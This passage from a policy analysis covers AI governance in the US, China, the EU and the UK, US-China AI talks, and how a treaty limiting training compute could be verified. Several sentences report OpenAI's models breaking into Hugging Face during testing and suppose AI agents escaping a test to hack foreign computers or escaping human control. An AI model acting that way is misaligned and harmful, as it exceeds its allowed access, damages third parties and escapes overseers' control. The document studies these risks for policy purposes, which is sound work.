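| Companies limit the rate of progress, with legal support | No limit and no antitrust exemption |
| Democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments | Trump rejects global oversight but keeps his own talks with Xi |

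The accord is voluntary because it creates no regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that it "may" eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but set no condition for doing so. Trump called the document "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he also compared it to a constitution. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety.

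On the same day, Trump signed his order on the term "Super Intelligence", announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and asked Congress to write the term into law. If Congress did so, people who want to ban superintelligence would need another word for it, because a ban using the official term would cover every AI system in the country.

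### Can securities law enforce a voluntary promise?

Officials argue that the accord has more force than it appears to. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, and others believe that outside audits and reports to the board carry severe consequences under securities law that rival those of traditional government oversight.

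Securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about anything important. If an auditor tells a company's board that its controls could not stop a model from hacking a bank, the directors can no longer claim ignorance. If the company then assures investors that its controls are sound and the model does hack a bank, the company's shares will probably fall, and investors who lost money can sue. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can also take action. Fear of this might persuade the board to fix the problem or even postpone the model's release.

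This incentive is real, but it protects investors rather than the public. A company can usually satisfy securities law by disclosing a danger, without removing it. Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and still planned to sell them shares. Such a warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they were not told of the danger.

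Securities law also applies unevenly. Google, Meta and Nvidia report regularly to public shareholders, but OpenAI does not. On the day of the accord, Altman said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The ban on fraud also covers private share sales, but outsiders learn much less about a private company and would have more trouble noticing a false statement. Investors generally sue after the damage is done, which is too late to prevent the kind of disaster Amodei fears.

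### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, so he knows the law officials are relying on. The other members include Kupor, Ferguson and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

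The Force has 120 days to do its work, or until about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, and its recommendations will go to the president. Kupor told Curi that the work might result in dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies. He opposed detailed legislation because it could quickly become obsolete, and promised that the group's report would not be a "Ph.D. dissertation". Trump told the group to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

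The administration's old disagreements continue around the Force. Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, which by October had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael worry that regulation or a slowdown would reduce competition. Clayton has to get these officials to work together, much as he does with the intelligence agencies.

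Bessent and Wiles are the companies' most likely allies, but they have pushed for the government to see new models before release, not for slower development. If they prevailed, there would probably be more reviews. Ferguson and Michael, both members of the Force, have each quarrelled with companies that want a slowdown. Kupor said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win. The officials therefore disagree about oversight but share the assumption that led Trump to reject Amodei's plan.

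### Has any company slowed down?

There is little public sign that the AI companies have slowed down. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced products, including a personal assistant, meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. It was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors. American developers have released stronger models since then, and the largest technology companies still expect to spend more on data centres in 2027 than in 2026.

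These facts are not conclusive. A model released in November may result from decisions made in the spring, so a slowdown that began in September might not affect releases until 2027. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing could also make it easier for the company to slow down later, because public shareholders would probably press for faster growth.

The lawsuit makes the question harder to answer, because a company that publicly slowed down and cited Amodei's proposal would give the plaintiffs evidence that the alleged agreement existed. Its lawyers would probably advise it to give another explanation or say nothing.

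## Do other governments put speed first?

China, the European Union and the United Kingdom offer a partial test of whether any government in Trump's place would refuse to slow the AI industry. All three want AI to make them richer and worry about falling behind, but they differ in what they require of developers and who enforces those requirements.

### China

The Chinese government wants people to use AI almost everywhere. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But the government also controls what chatbots may say.

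Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

A technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the state to discrimination and copyright infringement, and requires companies to test for them with at least 2,000 questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so a company cannot comply by building a chatbot that avoids China altogether.

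In practice this is close to a licence for release, and it delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot. But the rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do not delay development.

Chinese officials chose this limit deliberately. Their first draft, in April 2023, also covered research and development and required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. In the final version three months later, they dropped both provisions and promised to encourage innovation. A general AI law was in the cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025.

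China's leaders have also addressed catastrophic risk, mostly through speeches and guidance. The government added AI incidents to its national emergency plan in February 2025. Two months later, Xi told the Communist Party's leadership that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early-warning systems. In September 2025, a government-backed standards committee published a voluntary safety framework that discusses loss of human control and the use of AI to make weapons. The compulsory assessment is mainly about content, so a dangerous model could pass it.

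Chinese courts may add some pressure. According to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2* (2026), a recent opinion from the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so harm alone does not make the provider liable. But official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

### China's draft export controls

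In 2026 Chinese officials became more concerned about AI leaving the country. In April they blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that had developed an AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore. The deal was worth at least $2 billion. By July they were talking with leading technology companies about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to three unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

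On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Some of them, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software, could not leave China at all. Others would need a licence. As 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains, the core technology of a large model would need one if the model met any of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
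- the model has at least two trillion parameters (another name for weights)
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Biden and California used the first of these as the threshold for who had to file reports, and China would use the same number to decide which models are too valuable to transfer freely.

The draft has large exemptions. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the controls would not cover technology that a company had already released openly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds the limit of two trillion parameters but would be exempt because anyone can download it. The controls would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also exceeds the limit, because Baidu has kept it closed.

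Exporters had to begin registering certain transfers on the day the ministries published the draft. The process was quick for at least two companies. Six days after publication, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, emphasises a second aim of stopping core technologies from flowing abroad. Neither aim requires Chinese developers to train models more slowly. The controls might lose them some foreign deals, as the Manus decision did, so Beijing is willing to sacrifice some growth for security, but it has not shown that it would sacrifice progress at the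 frontier.

### The European Union

Of the four governments, the EU has the most demanding law for frontier developers. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, presents the 2024 law as a response to the risks of AI that also "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The Commission, the EU's executive, also has plans for growth, and in February 2025 it announced a scheme to raise €200 billion of investment in AI.

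The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks these developers must address.

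A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it set their own limits on acceptable risk in advance, and give the Commission a safety report when they release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law, but no developer needs the Commission's permission to train or release a model.

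These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test a model, and order the developer to fix problems or withdraw the model, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual sales of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also evaluate models before release, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

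The Commission may struggle to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents already existed, but it may not have covered models being tested, and the Commission could not yet punish anyone for failing to report.

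### What Europe postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff and banks use to judge borrowers. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Companies that build high-risk AI into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028, a year longer than before.

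In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. Governments were not ready either. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for enforcement, which they were due to do by August 2025. In February 2025 the Commission had also dropped a separate proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

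The amendment left the duties on frontier developers in place. The only developers with longer to comply are those whose models were on sale before August 2025. They have until August 2027, as the original law already provided. The EU therefore delayed rules for the many European businesses that use AI but kept them for the few companies, mostly American, that build the most capable models. It would have done the opposite if its main fear had been slowing frontier AI.

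Europe can regulate frontier AI more easily because it has little of that industry to lose. Mistral is the main exception, and the French government fought hard for it during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. European leaders also took care to shield their armed forces and intelligence services from the Act, which exempts AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

The Act is unlikely to slow frontier development much, because a developer that finds it too burdensome can delay its European launch and keep training, much as Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024.

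### The United Kingdom

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, before the Americans renamed theirs. He said it would concentrate on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A few days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI. The British government complained that the text did too little to address national security.

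Under its new name, the institute continued to test frontier models, including Kimi K3. But it has no legal power to demand a model from a developer, so it depends on developers to cooperate.

Britain's governing Labour Party proposed binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 election manifesto. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the idea in vaguer terms, but the government has never published a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration. Ministers also wanted investment, and when Trump visited in September 2025, American technology companies promised to spend £31 billion in Britain.

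Prime Minister Andy Burnham changed the tone on 30 November 2026. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and asked countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In a letter about the growing risks published the same day, the AI Security Institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and Burnham thought the speed of the attack suggested that they had used AI.

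Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

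Taken literally, the first guardrail could require a slowdown. A government that insisted on human control would have to stop companies from building a more powerful model until somebody could prove that safety methods would work on it. Burnham did not draw that conclusion, and the measures he set out at home do not bind the developers of frontier models. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, offered companies the institute's help with testing, and promised a cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

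### The Paris Call

Three weeks before Burnham spoke, President Emmanuel Macron of France had tried to get governments and companies to make joint commitments through the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which was open for signature on 9 November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed at first, and others could still join, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

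The United States and China did not sign Macron's Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions, so the US administration was willing to talk about the subject.

The signatories agreed to develop common methods for evaluating models, publish the results that are not sensitive, and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. They also promised to have ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use, but each developer decides when to use them.

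A French safety group, CeSIA, complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limit on risk. Its commitment to comply with national safety standards covers a model's whole life, including development, but has little effect in countries without such standards. Still, Britain's signature suggests its government had become more willing to differ from Washington since February 2025.

### Do security concerns lead to light rules?

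| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Dominance in AI | Wide adoption, with political control | Trustworthy AI and growth | Growth, and since late 2026 human control |
| Binding duties on frontier developers | None specific to AI in federal law; disclosure in some states | Registration and content tests before public release | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None specific to frontier AI |
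| Main enforcer | States, and federal officials using older security laws | Internet regulator | The Commission's AI Office | None; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement |
| Delayed or dropped | Biden's reporting duty; the 90-day review | Duties on research; the general AI law | High-risk rules; the liability law | The promised AI bill |

In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) argues that few outside the White House and its allies want AI to accelerate without government ground rules. China and the EU are evidence for this, since both have such rules. Britain has asked for international rules without writing its own. But none of the four governments has imposed a substantial slowdown, and each has dropped or delayed rules that it thought would hold its economy back. They disagree much more about how to regulate AI than about whether to slow it.

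Security concerns can lead governments to deregulate, censor or require safety tests, depending on which danger officials have in mind. Trump's officials worry most about losing a race with a rival, which is a reason to remove rules. Chinese leaders share that fear, but they also fear losing political control at home, so they inspect chatbots before release. European rules put duties on developers to reduce the risk of cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

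The executive's relationship with its regulators explains more. China's internet regulator is also an office of the Communist Party and answers to a commission that Xi leads, so he has no rival to fear when it gains power. The European Commission proposed the AI Act and now enforces it, so it has a reason to defend the law. Trump, by contrast, faces states and foreign governments that he cannot direct. In all three places, the executive has been more comfortable with strong powers when it holds them itself.

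Britain does not fit this explanation. A British government with a majority in Parliament could create an AI regulator, choose its powers and appoint its head, and no state legislature would compete with it. Yet Britain has fewer binding rules for frontier developers than California. Control over regulators may make an executive less afraid of strong rules, but it does not give the executive a reason to want them. Britain's dependence on American models and investment better explains why it has fewer rules.

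How strict a government can be also depends on what it has to lose. The EU can be strict with frontier developers because most of them are foreign. However, China has its own frontier industry and still makes companies register, so a government with domestic frontier developers can impose binding duties if it designs them to spare research.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the governments differ in many ways at once and influence one another. British ministers watched Washington before deciding on a bill, and Chinese officials reacted to American models such as Mythos. European enforcement is only four months old, and much of what Chinese officials ask of companies never becomes public. A change of leader can matter as much as any lasting feature of a country, as it did when Trump replaced Biden.

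South Korea has strong reasons to put speed first, because it borders a hostile nuclear-armed state and wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Even so, its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government then promised companies at least a year without fines.

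## Could the United States and China agree to slow down together?

The security argument against slowing down depends on the assumption that China would keep developing AI if the United States slowed. A joint slowdown would address that objection, provided each government could verify that the other was complying. Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, but neither is known to have proposed a slowdown, so the assumption remains untested.

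### What the two presidents agreed

The talks followed a narrow understanding that Biden and Xi reached in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to check compliance, and they gave up little, because neither government wanted AI to make that decision.

A Fudan University commentary (2026) credited Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. But the main new institutions were boards for trade and investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes the trade board as a way to bargain over farm goods and energy while leaving the hardest subjects, including AI and advanced chips, "outside the room".

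The September meeting in Washington produced more. A few days before it, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. At the meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the alert channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), they also agreed that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

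The two governments have used different terms for AI when describing their planned talks. The White House announced that both sides would refer to it as "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China, in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless here, but a treaty limiting AI would depend on both sides defining the limit the same way.

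The alert channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If Chinese AI agents escaped during a test and broke into American computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could warn Washington before the United States retaliated. But as of mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

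In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

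The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers first to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. He also insisted that American developers must keep their lead.

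The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. On the same day, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation in front of other Pacific leaders.

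### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

A government that believed superintelligence would decide the future would be hard to talk out of building it. Some evidence suggests that China's leaders think this way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to take *tongyong* AI seriously, a term that can mean either artificial general intelligence or the kind of general-purpose AI that already exists. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been clearer that his company's goal is general intelligence, and Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence.

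China's national policy sets targets for adopting AI rather than for building general intelligence. In July 2025 Xi Jinping questioned whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars. He was worried about waste and might still favour a concentrated national effort, but the remark does not sound like a call for an all-out race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans had little evidence for their claim that China was racing to build general intelligence for strategic dominance.

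Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell them, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. A government trying to win quickly would probably have bought every chip it could get. This too suggests that Beijing is preparing for a long contest and is willing to accept some delay to become independent of American suppliers.

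Chinese officials have more evidence of American intentions. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission set up by Congress to study China advised it to back a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build general intelligence. They also quote Meta's Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 favoured measures that "slow geopolitical rivals".

Nobody can rule out a secret Chinese project, but it would have to compete with companies such as Moonshot for China's scarce advanced chips. The public evidence suggests that Chinese companies are trying hard to match American models, while the government cares more about using AI and making its own chips. A government with those priorities might accept a slowdown, depending on the terms.

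The terms would be hard to agree on because China is behind. Washington would prefer that both countries stop on the same date, which would preserve the American lead, while Beijing would prefer that they stop at the same level of ability, which would let China continue until it caught up. China has resisted formal nuclear talks for a similar reason, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). In Shenzhen, the three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable.

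Xi's public statements are friendlier to cooperation than Trump's. In September Xi said the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). He gives up nothing by saying this, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the one ahead to slow down. His response to an American offer with a specific limit and inspections would reveal much more about his intentions than another speech.

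### What would a treaty limit?

Negotiators would first have to choose what to measure. Most proposals limit the computing power used in training rather than what models can do, because computing power depends on physical chips that inspectors can count.

One of the most detailed proposals for a joint slowdown is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and submit it to monitoring.

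A rough calculation shows what inspectors would have to look for. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but developers typically get about 40% of that, so one chip can do about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. The table also assumes that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Size of training run | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Electricity |
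|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

The largest of these runs uses as much electricity as a town and needs a data centre that a satellite can photograph. The smallest would fit into about ten racks in an ordinary office building. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce than a low one, but it permits more powerful models. The 16-chip rule is meant to make a low limit easier to enforce, because a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

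Any fixed limit also loosens over time. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, developers could do with 10^24 operations what had taken eight times as many two years earlier. The coalition would have to keep lowering the limit or stop researchers from finding better methods.

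Scher and colleagues propose legal bans on research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating on the agreement easier. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a new idea can fit in a notebook, so inspectors would have to monitor what scientists were working on. They concede that new training methods could undermine the agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

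### Counting chips and checking their use

New chips are fairly easy to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could record each chip when it left the factory and later visit data centres to check that it was still there.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If they were as powerful as H100s, 140,000 chips could do four training runs of 10^26 operations at once. China would have to declare chips that American law had barred it from buying, and it would be unlikely to do so without an amnesty.

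Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, because a data centre that answers customers' questions looks much like one that trains a new model. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and gives inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy, which commits it to that version without revealing the weights.
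2. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the training at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats those stretches and checks that the results match the fingerprints.
4. Inspectors compare the work the developer has declared with the total the chips could have done. A large gap suggests hidden training.

The hardest requirement to meet is a computer that both sides trust. American companies would not give Chinese inspectors access to their model weights, and Chinese officials would suspect that American chips contained hidden features for spying on China or disabling the chips.

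Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by combining six methods, so that a government could cheat only by defeating several of them. One method uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. They warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices, and that a government could abuse the surveillance. Their analysis also covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips, so it would suit a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 operations better than the 10^24 that Scher and colleagues want.

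A government could try to hide a training run that broke the agreement by spreading it across many small sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that a company could train one model in data centres thousands of kilometres apart without much extra time or money, though it was considering companies that cannot get enough electricity in one place. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 100 sites with 320 chips each. Small sites would be harder to spot in photographs, but each would need staff, equipment and fast connections to the others, which would make it easier for an employee to expose the project.

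Inspectors would not have to catch every violation immediately. If both countries agreed to stop but one secretly kept working at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, it would gain *s* × *t* months of progress before the other found out *t* months later. A hidden Chinese project at a quarter of normal speed would gain three months in a year, so a United States that started six months ahead would still lead by three. China would have no lead to protect it, and a hidden American project of the same kind would widen the gap from six months to nine, so Beijing has at least as much reason as Washington to demand strict inspections. Both sides would need faster detection if AI sped up its own development, because even a small secret project could then pull ahead.

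A joint rule on testing models before release would be much easier to check, since product launches are public. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods could lead to such a rule, but the rule would hardly slow development.

### Four attempts to restrain a weapon

Rival states have tried several times to limit weapons they were afraid to let each other have.

| Case | Military value at the time | How each side could detect cheating | Result |
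|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Potentially decisive, and only the United States had the bomb | An international authority would own or control the dangerous mines and plants | The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | High, but states could still test underground | Distant instruments could pick up fallout and other traces of a test | The signatories moved their tests underground |
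| Renunciation of biological weapons, 1969–1972 | Low for a country with nuclear weapons | The treaty provided for no inspections | The United States ended its programme, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Doubtful, because an attacker could overwhelm defences with more warheads | Satellites could see large radars and launch sites | The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 |

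The Baruch Plan failed largely because the two sides disagreed over who would give up what first. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, offered to dispose of his country's bombs once the international authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. It suspected that the United States meant to keep its monopoly. American tests at Bikini Atoll during the negotiations added to that suspicion. A proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead would meet the same suspicion in Beijing. To overcome it, Washington would probably have to offer something early, such as access to chips for uses that inspectors could check.

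The planners of 1946 also recognised that civilian and military nuclear work shared many of the same steps, which is why they wanted international ownership as well as inspections. The problem is worse for AI, because the same model can write software for a bank or attack a bank's systems. But neither government seems at all likely to hand its AI companies to an international authority.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned all nuclear tests except those underground, because negotiators could not agree on how to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. A limit on large training runs could similarly lead companies to shift their effort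 to work it doesn't cover, such as improving algorithms and getting more out of existing models. The limit might still delay progress somewhat, because testing those methods also requires computing power.

Biological weapons were easier to give up because they were slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country that already had nuclear weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them in 1972. It then built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

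The Soviet programme is the best reason to distrust a promise without inspections, and AI data centres would hide violations even better than civilian laboratories did. The programme also supports Baker and colleagues' emphasis on whistleblowers, since a single insider revealed what satellites had not detected.

The ABM Treaty was easier to police because missile defences need big radars that take years to build. American satellites spotted an illegal one near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and six years later the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. Satellites could also find a giant data centre, but six years is far too long to settle a dispute when one country leads the other in AI by only months.

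No country in these cases gave up a weapon that it considered decisive and irreplaceable. That makes an AI agreement less likely if both governments see frontier models as the atomic bombs of this century. But a superintelligence that escaped human control would be useless to the country that built it. If both governments came to expect the next generation of models to escape control, they might see those models more as Nixon saw germ weapons, as a danger to their owner with little military value. Trump's talk of a hoax is incompatible with that view, though Xi's calls for human control are at least compatible with it.

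The comparison with weapons has limits because frontier AI is also a commercial product. Governments paid for nuclear weapons and could stop making them without putting a profitable industry out of business. An AI agreement would cost companies sales and investors money, and its inspections could expose trade secrets to foreigners. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention shows that the risk to trade secrets is manageable. Its inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants under rules that protect confidential information.

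Commercial development also makes secrecy harder. Companies advertise their best models, and their researchers publish papers and change jobs. These sources would reveal more about American projects than about Chinese ones, because the Chinese government can silence employees and journalists more easily. American negotiators would therefore want more inspections in China than they might think necessary at home, and China would object to unequal treatment.

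### The UN's one-year deadline

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, tests and basic oversight requirements.

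These proposals do not amount to a slowdown, although Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" in September. Many countries at the summit also wanted more AI. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of chips for poorer countries to share.

Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the framework should include common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The council can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Neither country has a veto in the General Assembly, which acts by majority vote but can only make recommendations on such matters. The Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026 over American objections, so it can make some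 progress without American support, but it can't impose limits on American companies.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so he will not be there to pursue the deadline. *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), an Al Jazeera report carried by Dominican Republic Post, notes that he has become increasingly vocal about AI as his term nears its end. He also set an earlier deadline, calling in 2023 for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still asking countries to begin negotiating one.

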